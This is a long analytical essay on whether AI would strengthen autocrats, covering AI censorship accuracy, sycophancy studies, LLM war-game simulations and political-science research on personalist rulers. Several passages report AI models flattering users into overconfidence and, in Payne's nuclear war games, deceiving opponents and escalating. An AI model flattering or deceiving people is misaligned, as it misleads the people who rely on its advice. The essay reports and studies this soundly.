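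In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. He assembled 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had built for the purpose. According to his earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell further in political crises, when people were more willing to reveal what they really thought.

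Yang then tried to fix this with more data of the same kind, but it made almost no difference. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it cannot recover opinions that people have not expressed. Suppose that 40% of a country is angry with the government, and that only one angry person in 20 says so online. The data will show 2% discontent. Ten million posts will give a more precise estimate of that 2% than ten thousand would, but the government will still not know whether 40% of its people are angry and one in 20 of them says so, or 4% are angry and half of them say so.

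The model became significantly more accurate when Yang added posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who were discussing similar subjects without censorship. Farrell points out that this makes autocracies partly dependent on freer countries for knowledge of their own citizens.

The improvement has limits. Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Weibo users write in puns and slang that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and that foreign workers hired to imitate them would not know the references. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, has reason to want the censors to fail, but he also describes how fast they can work. After a live broadcast in September 2025 caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150, one user of the messaging app WeChat found that his joke about immortality never reached his colleague. Platforms still send ambiguous cases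 to human reviewers.

Yang's experiment is the best evidence for the pessimists, and his university, Purdue, says that the *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted the paper. But the experiment measures how well AI finds posts to censor, and a ruler can miss some forbidden jokes and still have a fair idea of the public mood. He can also look at whether people who praise the government online are moving their savings abroad or downloading software to get around the censors. These actions are harder to fake than a post.

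### Models that have read foreign text

Developers train current language models on text from much of the world's internet, including histories of the Great Leap, dissidents' memoirs and uncensored arguments in Chinese. This is the same kind of foreign data that improved Yang's results, but there is much more of it. A government using such a model does not need its own citizens' posts to train it to recognize dissent.

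The mixture of training data still favours whoever publishes most. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike had more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, had 1.3 million. When he asked ChatGPT why Mao was a great leader, it praised Mao more in Chinese than in English.

Chinese companies also censor their models deliberately. Rules in effect since 2023 forbid generative AI from producing content that might incite subversion or damage the country's image. Jennifer Pan and a colleague compared Chinese and American models and found that the Chinese ones censored more even when answering in English. *Inside the black box* (2026) reports their conclusion that deliberate intervention may have mattered more than training data. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also treats models' refusals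 as an extension of state censorship, which concentrates on information that could help people act together.

If the censorship is mostly deliberate, it need not affect the ruler. China's leaders have long received classified bulletins with news that newspapers are not allowed to print, and engineers could give them a version of a model without the public restrictions. Distortions from the training data would be much harder to remove.

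Such a model would contain a great deal of information about how discontent has developed in other places and times, but it could not show what people in Henan thought of their local government last week. That would take recent, honest evidence from Henan, which repression makes scarce. Private conversations with chatbots might provide some, since people confide in them. But once users learned that the police were reading, they would become as careful with a chatbot as they are on Weibo. Foreign text therefore solves Yang's problem of recognizing dissent but leaves much of the problem of measuring it.

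### Flattery

Even a model with good information may give its user the answers he wants to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models according to people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a few days because it made the model's answers so flattering. The company said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its checks on sycophancy.

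Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace, and they trusted that model more.

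Steve Rathje and colleagues found the same preference in political discussions. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), with 3,285 participants, brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and made them more confident in those opinions. Chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, so they could not be relied on to notice the flattery.

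A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. If someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two, the chatbot can keep offering sequences that rise by two. Each one fits, so the user grows more confident without learning that the real rule is different. People found the rule about as rarely with ordinary chatbots as with ones instructed to flatter, and about five times as often when they saw examples chosen without regard to their guess. A ruler who asks for evidence that his war is going well could be misled in the same way by a page of accurate facts.

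None of the participants in these experiments was a head of state. A head of state has intelligence services and rival advisers, and he may have learned to distrust praise. But he may also have gone twenty years without hearing anyone contradict him, so an agreeable AI would seem normal to him. Any claim about which of these factors matters more would be a guess.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

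Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested how seven language models respond to international crises, using 400 expert-written scenarios in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and Alibaba's Qwen2 was among the more aggressive. The models also tended to recommend more restraint for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A ruler's choice of supplier could therefore affect the advice he gets without his knowing it.

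In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes tried to deceive them. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare, and no model chose to surrender or make a major concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

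This is some reason to doubt that an AI strategist would be cautious. But Payne's models were making the decisions themselves, in a game where nobody could die, and different instructions or later models might produce other results. Neither study had a model advise a leader who had already made up his mind, as Mao had at Lushan and Putin had before the invasion of Ukraine. The experiments on flattery suggest that a model might go along with such a leader, and the crisis simulations suggest that its own advice might be no milder, but nobody has tested both tendencies together with a real decision-maker.

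### Candid models and retraining

A ruler who wants candid advice can get more of it from AI than most rulers got from their advisers. He can tell a model to argue against his plan, or describe the plan as a rival's and ask what is wrong with it. He can also put the same question to several companies' models and compare the answers. He can do all this without finding a subordinate brave enough to disagree with him, which Mao had made very difficult by 1960.

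A ruler can also change a model whose answers displease him. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's concerns, as The New York Times reported in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). Musk's customers can use another chatbot, but an autocrat could change the model that his whole government consults.

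Mao needed weeks of meetings to dismiss Peng Dehuai, and the party leaders who attended all learned what Peng had said. A ruler can have an AI model retrained in private. He may even end up with a model that produces flattering answers without ever asking for one, by complaining about one answer at a time. His engineers would have good reason to adjust the model before he complains.

A ruler could guard against his own temper by giving someone else control of the model and the right to refuse his changes. But that person would then decide what the ruler gets to know, and the ruler could still dismiss him, as Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai.

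## The decisions of rulers with few constraints

Once a ruler can dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, his decisions depend largely on his own judgement. Political scientists have compared such personalist rulers with other autocrats on the wars they start, the nuclear weapons they seek, the repression they use and the growth of their economies.

### Which autocracies start wars

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that dictatorships differ too much for a simple contrast with democracies to be useful. She sorted them into four types by whether insiders can punish the leader for a failed policy and whether the people with power are civilians or military officers. Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) uses the same types to study who starts militarized disputes, which Colgan also measured for petrostates.

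| Type | Can insiders remove the leader? | Civilian or military? | Country-years, 1945–2000 | How often it starts disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilian | 627 | About as often as democracies |
| Junta | Yes | Military | 294 | More often than machines |
| Boss | No | Civilian | 548 | More often than machines |
| Strongman | No | Military | 584 | Most often |

The most useful comparison for AI is between machines and bosses. Both are civilian regimes, and they differ mainly in whether anybody can remove the leader. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party was a machine, and Saddam Hussein, who had never served as an officer, was a boss.

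Weeks argues that bosses and strongmen fight more because nobody can punish them for a defeat, their subordinates tend to tell them they will win, and the men who reach such positions are more inclined to use force in the first place.

The book also finds that machines win wars about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen are significantly more likely to lose. They are also far more likely to stay in office after losing, like the secure rulers in the earlier calculation of when to gamble.

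Three political scientists reviewed the book in a 2016 roundtable, and Weeks replied (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*). One of them, Alex Weisiger, pointed out that the four types cover 2,053 country-years of autocracy but leave out 1,475 from new or unstable regimes and 1,446 from stable autocracies that fit none of the types. Most of these stable autocracies are monarchies. Some might count as machines, since a king's relatives can depose him, and Weisiger thought it an open question whether adding them would change the results.

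Weisiger also noticed that communist states account for more than 60% of the machine years, so he ran a preliminary test of whether ideology could explain the machines' peaceful record. Communists who believed that history was on their side might have avoided risky wars whatever their colleagues could do to them. In the test, the peaceful record came mainly from the non-communist machines, such as Mexico, Kenya and Malaysia.

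The results on juntas are the weakest. Weeks counts three defeats in eight wars, but Japan fought four of the eight between 1937 and 1945, and only the Pacific War is counted as a defeat. Juntas lost five of eight if the war in China and the border war at Nomonhan were also defeats, or three of five if Japan's four wars are treated as one long failed war. Either way, juntas would have lost about as often as personal
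ist regimes, even though a junta's leader answers to his fellow officers.

Hein Goemans objected that the study's data include a separate entry for every country a ruler might have attacked in each year. One peaceful year in Mexico therefore appears many times, which can make the results seem more certain than they are. Weeks answered that the best predictors of war, such as distance and trade, describe pairs of countries and need data in that form. Goemans also complained that a regime's type stays the same for years, so it cannot explain why a ruler attacks in one year and not another.

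Brian Lai and Dan Slater's *Institutions of the offensive* (2006), a study of disputes from 1950 to 1992, argues that political scientists pay too much attention to whether one man makes the decisions. It puts more weight on whether a regime controls its elites and public through a party or through the army. Military regimes, it argues, start more disputes because they have less support at home. This is close to Chiozza and Goemans's idea of gambling for survival, and it could explain why strongmen are more warlike than bosses, since both lack constraints but a ruler without a party has more to fear.

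If Weeks is right, AI that freed the leader of a strong party from his colleagues would make him more likely to start wars. If Lai and Slater are right, it would make much less difference, because the party would still keep order.

### Nuclear weapons

Earlier research had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that this result came from grouping all autocracies together. If personalist rulers are much more likely than party leaders to seek the bomb, the average for the two groups can still be close to the rate for democracies. When Way and Weeks separated the types, personalist regimes were substantially more likely than any others to pursue nuclear weapons, and this result held when they used different dates for when each country began its pursuit.

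Researchers offer two explanations for why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons. Such a ruler worries more about foreign powers overthrowing him, and fewer people can stop him from spending heavily on a weapon that may take decades to build and bring sanctions on the country. Only the second explanation concerns a lack of constraint. A ruler whom AI had made safe from his own generals would still have reason to fear a foreign attack, so he might want nuclear weapons as much as before.

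The finding rests on few cases, because only about 20 countries have seriously tried to build a nuclear weapon. Some of those attempts also failed. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer explains why Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi never got a weapon. Neither could properly oversee his scientists, and Libya hardly had the institutions to run such a programme. When Qaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, much of the equipment he had bought was still in its crates. North Korea's ruling family did succeed, so personal rule does not always ruin a technical project. But poor management has helped limit the damage from some very ambitious rulers, and AI might improve their management.

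### Repression

Researchers have also measured how personal a regime is by degrees, instead of sorting regimes into types. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used such a measure in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* and found that, on average, repression increases as a dictator concentrates power in his own hands and insiders grow weaker. Kaire's work suggested that strong insiders can also push a ruler into repression, but the two findings are compatible because Kaire was explaining what happens when a dictatorship opens its economy.

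Researchers cannot directly observe a ruler's freedom of action, so they measure personalism by what he has done. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of how dictators concentrate power after failed coups, lists the items in one widely used index. They include whether the ruler personally controls the security forces, whether he has created a paramilitary group, whether he appoints people only for their loyalty, and whether he has purged the military.

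A ruler who purges his officers therefore gets a higher score for personalism, and if he imprisons or shoots them, he may also get a worse score for human rights. To that extent, personalism and measured repression would rise together even if personal power had no effect on how he treated anyone else. A new paramilitary force raises the same problem, since a ruler may create one because he is planning a crackdown. The finding would be more convincing if it held for repression of ordinary people and for an index that excluded purges and paramilitary forces.

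The problem is less serious for war, because none of those items mentions foreign policy. It could still arise through hindsight, since an expert who knows that Saddam invaded Kuwait may be more inclined to believe that nobody in Baghdad could have stopped him.

### Economic growth

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual rulers affect economic growth. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader is weak evidence of the leader's effect. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of those deaths did not depend on the economy. They had growth figures for 57 such deaths.

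They then asked whether growth changed more than usual, in either direction, after a leader died. It did in autocracies, but they detected no such change in democracies. They estimate that replacing a leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would leave a country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

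This is the best evidence that constraints reduce the influence of one person's qualities, because the timing of the deaths was close to random. It also shows how widely outcomes vary, since replacing an autocrat could greatly raise or lower growth, whereas the studies of war and repression measure how often something bad happens. China's economy grew far faster in the decades after Mao's death in 1976 than it had under him.

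In *Making Autocracy Work*, Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu examined the same wide spread in performance and concluded that in successful autocracies, insiders could remove a bad leader without losing power themselves. In their data, autocracies that performed well changed leaders more often than those that performed badly. This is surprising, because a booming economy ought to make a leader's job safer. It suggests that an autocracy does well partly because its leader can be replaced, and AI might make that impossible.

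In *Leader Value Added* (2020), William Easterly and Steven Pennings concluded that average growth under a leader is a poor guide to his own contribution. They adapted a method that education researchers use to rate teachers. A class may do well because it has a good teacher or because it happened to get bright pupils that year, and the fewer years of results there are, the less credit the teacher should get. Growth similarly jumps around because of harvests, commodity prices and wars.

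A simple version of the method gives a leader this share of the credit for unusual growth:

σ² / (σ² + s²/T),

where σ is how much leaders really differ in their effect on growth, s is how much growth varies from year to year for other reasons, and T is the number of years he governs. Take Jones and Olken's 1.5 points for σ, and a ruler whose country grew 4 points a year faster than normal for eight years. If growth usually varies by 2.5 points from year to year, he deserves credit for about 3 of the 4 points. If it varies by 5 points, as it might in a poor country that exports one crop, he deserves credit for only 1.7.

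Autocracies tend to have more volatile economies and less reliable statistics, so some of the gap between their best and worst economic results is chance. This is a good reason to distrust lists of economic miracles and catastrophes as evidence of how having few constraints affects a ruler's performance. It does not refute Jones and Olken, who compared many leaders' deaths and did not rate individual leaders.

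### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Looking at who was present when a ruler made a particular decision helps to establish whether anyone could have stopped it, which statistics of this kind cannot show.

Iraq owed tens of billions of dollars, some of it to Kuwait, when its war with Iran ended in 1988. In July 1990 Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil, which lowered the price, and of stealing oil from a field on the border. He invaded on 2 August, and the Republican Guard occupied Kuwait within about a day.

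Saddam Hussein planned the invasion of Kuwait with a handful of people, including his son-in-law Hussein Kamel and his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, was responsible for judging whether Iraq could hold Kuwait against the United States, but he later said he learned of the invasion only after it had happened. By his own account, he warned Saddam that autumn that Iraq would lose a war, and Saddam dismissed him.

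The civilians who knew had good reason to keep quiet. In July 1979, days after becoming president, Saddam had called a meeting of senior party members and had the names of supposed traitors read out on camera. Guards led the men away one at a time. Saddam had twenty-two of them executed and made other party officials join the firing squads.

Secrecy of this kind also misleads a ruler's enemies. Goemans, writing in Reiter and colleagues, notes that when a boss decides almost alone, few others know what he wants or how far he will go. Most Arab governments, and much of the American government, thought Saddam was bluffing to get money. If they had known he meant to take all of Kuwait, they might have deterred him with a clearer threat.

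Saddam then had five and a half months to withdraw before the United Nations' deadline of 15 January 1991, but did not. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and destroyed much of his army in a ground war that lasted about 100 hours.

Lack of constraint may be only part of the explanation. The political scientist F. Gregory Gause argues that Saddam went to war because he believed foreigners were using Iraq's debts and the low oil price to bring him down from within. If so, he took the risk of war to stay in power, and a ruler who felt safer might have left Kuwait alone. But even a frightened ruler could have settled for the border oilfield, and a colleague with the power to insist on that could have saved him from the war that followed.

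### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council and asked its members, one by one, whether Russia should recognize two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West one last chance to negotiate. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions instead of recognizing them. Three days later, Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

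Many of those officials did not know that they were discussing an invasion. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of it only hours before it began. When a businessman asked him who had advised the president, Lavrov reportedly named Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great. Russia's central bank had left about $300 billion of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them.

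One insider apparently did offer an alternative. Reuters reported that Dmitry Kozak, Putin's envoy on Ukraine, told Putin he had a provisional deal that would keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin went ahead with the invasion anyway. The Kremlin denied the report. If it is right, Putin had a competent adviser who was willing to speak up, but this made no difference because the adviser could not stop him.

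Accurate warnings were also publicly available, but they came from former officers who could do no more than write. On 3 February Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, predicted in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would fight and that there would be no quick victory. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, had already published an appeal against the war and called on Putin to resign.

Russia's security service seems to have told Putin something much more encouraging, and his troops advanced on Kyiv with supplies for only a few days. By early April they had retreated from the capital's outskirts. Better intelligence might have changed his mind, but he ignored Kozak's deal and two published warnings, so he might equally have ignored the same warnings from an AI model.

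Putin had gambled in much the same way before. By his own account, he decided to take Crimea in February 2014 at an all-night meeting with four security officials. The operation succeeded within weeks, with very little fighting, and made him more popular. His decision-making was hardly better than in 2022, but under erratic rule the same habits can produce a success and then a disaster. The Crimea operation probably encouraged him to trust his own judgement over other people's.

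### Two disasters by committee

Japan's leaders discussed going to war with the United States for months, in formal conferences with minutes and prepared papers. In July 1941 the Americans cut off most of Japan's oil, leaving it with reserves for perhaps two years. That August a government institute asked a group of promising young officials to simulate the war, and they concluded that Japan would lose. General Hideki Tojo, then army minister, heard their findings and replied that wars do not always go according to plan.

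The navy would have to do most of the fighting, and several of its leaders privately expected to lose. Eri Hotta describes in *Japan 1941* (2013) how none of them would say so officially. The navy had spent years asking for money to prepare for this war, and admitting that it could not win would have handed its budget to the army. The navy minister left the decision to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, who resigned in October. Tojo replaced him. The foreign and finance ministers held out at a conference on 1 November, then gave in, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five weeks later.

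Almost everyone at those conferences could have stopped the war, but the threat of removal pushed them towards it. Alexander Downes points out in Reiter and colleagues that either armed service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932, and about 1,400 troops had killed several senior figures in an attempted coup in 1936. A minister who opposed the war risked his job and possibly his life, but nobody would punish him for going along with it.

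A junta of the heads of the army, navy and air force governed Argentina in 1982. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had long wanted to seize the Falkland Islands. According to several histories, he supported General Leopoldo Galtieri's rise to the presidency in return for a promise to seize them. By early January they had decided to go ahead.

Goemans and Weeks agree that Galtieri had to keep Anaya happy but disagree about his motives. Goemans thinks Galtieri feared a coup and the punishment that would follow. Between 1945 and 1982, about 38% of the South American leaders who left office were forced out, and 76% of those ended up in exile, in prison or dead. Weeks replies that leaders of juntas like Argentina's seldom suffered much, and that Galtieri was imprisoned only after democracy returned, for the invasion itself. She argues that the officers had wanted the Falklands since before they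 took power and had little faith in diplomacy, so fear isn't needed to explain why they went to war.

The decision was also less foolish than it looks now. Weisiger notes that Britain had privately offered to give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and that retaking them would mean landing an army thousands of miles from home. An earlier junta had behaved more sensibly in December 1978, when it called off an invasion of Chile over three small islands hours before the attack was due to begin and accepted mediation by the Pope.

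In both countries power was shared, but only among men with similar interests. Admirals who all want a bigger navy, for example, do little to restrain one another. Leaders of the machines in Weeks's data may have been more restrained because they answered to people who stood to lose from a war and gain nothing, such as provincial party bosses and economic ministers. If AI made those people dispensable before it replaced the generals, a ruler might face more constraints than a personalist dictator and still be as likely to go to war.

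### Reckless men and unlimited power

To become a personalist ruler, a man has to take enormous risks, plotting against colleagues who will kill him if he fails. Most cautious people never try. Personalist rulers may therefore start wars because they were already reckless before they took power, and they might have started the same wars even with a politburo to constrain them.

Weeks's theory includes this as one reason such regimes are more warlike. Other research supports this. According to *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a War on the Rocks review of a study of leaders' backgrounds, leaders who came to power in a coup or after fighting in a rebellion are more likely to start wars, as are those who served in the military without seeing combat. Such traits often matter more in autocracies than in democracies. That fits Jones and Olken's result for growth and suggests that a leader's personality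 and freedom from constraints multiply each other's effects.

How much each contributes matters a great deal for AI, because a technology that removed the constraints on a ruler would not change his character. Suppose a ruler's chance of starting a war in a given year is as follows.

| | Cautious ruler | Reckless ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove him | 2% | 4% |
| Nobody can remove him | 3% | 10% |

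Suppose too that one party leader in ten is reckless, compared with six personalist rulers in ten. Party regimes would then start wars in 2.2% of years and personalist regimes in 7.2%, more than three times as often. If AI freed the same party leaders from their colleagues' constraints, their rate would rise only to 3.7%, because nine in ten of them would still be cautious. Attributing the whole gap to constraints would therefore overstate AI's effect, by predicting that it would triple the number of wars that party regimes start.

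The clearest way to separate the effect of weak constraints from that of a ruler's character is to compare the same ruler's decisions before and after his colleagues lose the power to constrain him. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, signed a treaty that gave Iran half of a disputed waterway. He became president in 1979, and in September 1980 he renounced the treaty and invaded Iran. Mao's record also got worse after 1958, when he stopped listening to other interests in the party. Neither case is conclusive. Iran had just had a revolution, its army was in disarray, and its new leaders were calling for Saddam's overthrow, so a more constrained Iraqi government might have been tempted to invade too.

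Famous cases are also misleading, because people remember personalist rulers for their catastrophes. Weeks's data contain 1,132 country-years under bosses and strongmen, and the great majority passed without a war. Alfredo Stroessner ruled Paraguay for 35 years and never invaded another country. Félix Houphouët-Boigny kept Ivory Coast at peace during his 33 years as president.

The power to overrule colleagues can even help a ruler make peace. In November 1977 Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced that he would go to Jerusalem and speak to the parliament of Israel, with which Egypt was still officially at war. His foreign minister resigned in protest, and so did the next man in line. A cabinet with a veto would probably have blocked the trip. Sadat went, and within five years Egypt had a peace treaty and had recovered the Sinai peninsula.

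Researchers may also misjudge who was constrained. Weeks classes Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser as a strongman when he stumbled into the 1967 war. Downes cites evidence that the head of the army, Abdel Hakim Amer, was a rival whom Nasser could not control, and who sent troops into Sinai without consulting him. Weeks accepts that the case is hard to classify. If Downes is right, Egypt's defeat came from a power struggle, and Nasser was better able to prevent another one after he purged Amer's men.

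### If AI widened a ruler's freedom

Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that autocrats would start more military disputes, seek nuclear weapons more often and repress their people more if AI freed them from constraint by insiders. Economic results would depend more on who was in charge. The change would be largest where insiders now have real power over a cautious civilian leader, and smallest in countries such as North Korea, where the ruler already faces few constraints.

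China is the most important case. Reiter and colleagues noted in 2016 that Weeks generally treats China since Mao as a machine, which implied that China was unlikely to start a dangerous dispute over Taiwan. In 2018 China abolished the limit on presidential terms. By the same reasoning, the risk is now higher, and technology that made Xi Jinping or a successor even less dependent on the party would raise it further.

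How far these rates would rise depends on how rulers escaped constraints. A party secretary who acquired a loyal automated army through ordinary procurement might be a cautious man, chosen by colleagues who valued caution, and the example above suggests a modest increase. Someone who used AI to seize power, as Forethought fears, would have risen through his own ambition, as Saddam and Qaddafi did. The old comparisons between personalists and party leaders would be a better guide to his behavior. Even a cautious ruler must eventually have a successor, and if insiders no longer choose that successor, they can't screen out reckless candidates.

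Past personalist rulers are a poor guide in other respects. They fought with armies they had weakened for fear of coups, on the advice of people who were afraid of them, which is probably one reason they lost so many wars. A ruler with AI might have a good army and forecasts that aren't distorted by fear. The forecasts could help him avoid hopeless wars, but with a good army there would be more wars he could expect to win. Data from 1945 to 2000 don't show which effect would be larger.

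No ruler in the studies of personalism has been as safe as AI might make him. Saddam Hussein slept in different houses to avoid assassins, and even Stalin worried about plots. These studies therefore cannot show whether a ruler with nobody left to fear would start more wars or fewer.

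## How long personal rule lasts, and whether its mistakes end it

If rulers with few constraints make more disastrous decisions, the disasters may cut their rule short. An autocrat who used AI to stop depending on his insiders could then lose much of the security he gained the first time he lost a war or bankrupted the country. The kinds of disaster that past regimes have survived can help show whether he would.

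### Rulers and their regimes

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), traced 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. By that definition, Egypt's regime survived Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 because a member of his inner circle took over. Iran's regime ended when the Shah fell in 1979, even though another autocracy replaced it.

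Rulers in the data lost power after about seven years on average, while regimes lasted about twice as long. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than one in four leadership changes led to democracy.

In military regimes, where the leader answers to other officers, 16% to 20% of leaders lost office in a given year, while about 13% of regimes fell. In monarchies, about 5% of leaders lost office and about 2% of regimes fell. In personalist regimes the two rates were close, because the regime usually fell with the ruler.

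Personalist regimes were also short-lived. Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of eight years, compared with 14 for all autocracies. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a later book by Geddes and her colleagues, reports that autocracies run through a dominant party last twice as long as those without one. Castro and Qaddafi, who ruled for decades, were among the few who reached what Svolik calls established autocracy.

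A regime can also become more or less personal over time. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, found that concentrating power in one man prolongs military-led regimes and shortens party-led ones. This is plausibly because a general who subdues his fellow officers has removed the people most likely to overthrow the regime, whereas a party leader who subdues his party has weakened the organization that would have outlived him. If AI also concentrated power in one man, it would make military regimes last longer but party regimes such as China's end sooner, even if it kept their leaders in office longer.

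Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the party regimes, but fewer than half of the military ones. Personalist rulers have good reason to fight to the end. Of those who lost office, 69% went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37% of party leaders. Even when democracy followed, 64% of personalist rulers met one of these fates, compared with 20% of party leaders. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a personalist ruler leaves behind no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity.

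A dictator's resistance to leaving power also affects what comes next. Fewer than one in five of the regimes overthrown by force were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or a decision by insiders. Conditions in the countries themselves may explain some of that difference, since democracy is harder to establish in a divided and violent society, however its dictator leaves.

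### Revolutionary regimes

Revolutionary regimes are the best examples of governments that made extreme decisions and still lasted a long time. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count twenty since 1900, including those in Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. In each, a movement from outside the state overthrew the old regime by force and then tried to remake society. Together they were responsible for the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, Stalin's Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cambodian genocide. They were also nearly twice as likely as other governments to be involved in wars.

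Yet 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the rest. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others. The strong parties that revolutionaries build don't fully explain the difference, because other party regimes were more than twice as likely to collapse in any given year.

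Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionary regimes last partly because they behave recklessly at the start. A new government seizes property, attacks religion or tries to export its revolution, and this provokes a civil war or a foreign attack. If the government survives, the war unites its leaders, gives it a large and loyal army and secret police, and destroys most of the organizations that might have opposed it later. Stalin's purge of 90% of his top officers in 1937–38 did not provoke a coup. In June 1941 he ignored warnings of a German invasion, which nearly destroyed the Soviet Union, and his colleagues still did not remove him.

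On their account, four of the twenty regimes were radical and soon lost to foreign armies: Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Pol Pot's Cambodia and the Taliban's first government in Afghanistan. Three others (Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau) backed away from their most provocative policies and avoided a serious war, but later had coups or civil wars. The remaining thirteen were radical and survived, eight of them still in power in 2022. Early extremism therefore brought down about a quarter of the radical regimes and may have strengthened the rest.

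Seventeen cases are few, and something else could explain the pattern. Levitsky and Way answer that revolutions happen where the state is weak or collapsing, which ought to make the new regime fragile. But they also note that all four regimes that fell early were in small, exposed countries. Russia and China are hard to conquer however old the regime is, so their size may account for some of the durability that the theory attributes to war.

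Stalin and Mao could also rely on millions of party members and soldiers who had fought for the revolution, and most personalist rulers have nothing similar. AI might give a ruler some of the same advantages without a revolution. He could use surveillance to break up rival organizations, and an automated force could obey him without having fought a war alongside him.

Automated repression might also stay effective for longer. Levitsky and Way expect revolutionary regimes to become less able to crush mass protests as the founding generation dies, because younger officers have less experience of violence and are less willing to fire on crowds. They cite a study that found a steep fall in the use of force against Soviet protests in the mid-1960s. This generational change would not affect machines. It does not always weaken human forces either. Iran's forces killed thousands of protesters in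 January 2026, 47 years after the country's revolution.

### Succession

Even a personalist ruler who defeats every conspiracy will eventually die, and preparing for his death can be dangerous. If he names an heir, ambitious insiders have somebody else to support, and the heir has a reason to seize power before the ruler dies. If he names nobody, insiders may fight over his job as soon as he falls ill. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

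Ahmed Sékou Touré, who ruled Guinea from 1958, moved his defence ministers every few years and left no clear rules for choosing his successor. He died in March 1984, and the army overthrew his regime just over a week later. Kenya's constitution provided for the vice-president to take over. Daniel arap Moi, who held that post, succeeded Jomo Kenyatta in 1978 and governed for 24 years.

Guinea's experience is unusual. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived the death in 92% of cases. Marovic (2022), a veteran of the movement that brought down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, accepts that someone from the ruler's circle usually takes over, but argues that the handover is still often a crisis. *Why Dictatorships Fall* finds that a crisis is especially likely when the ruler who dies has concentrated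 great power in his own hands.

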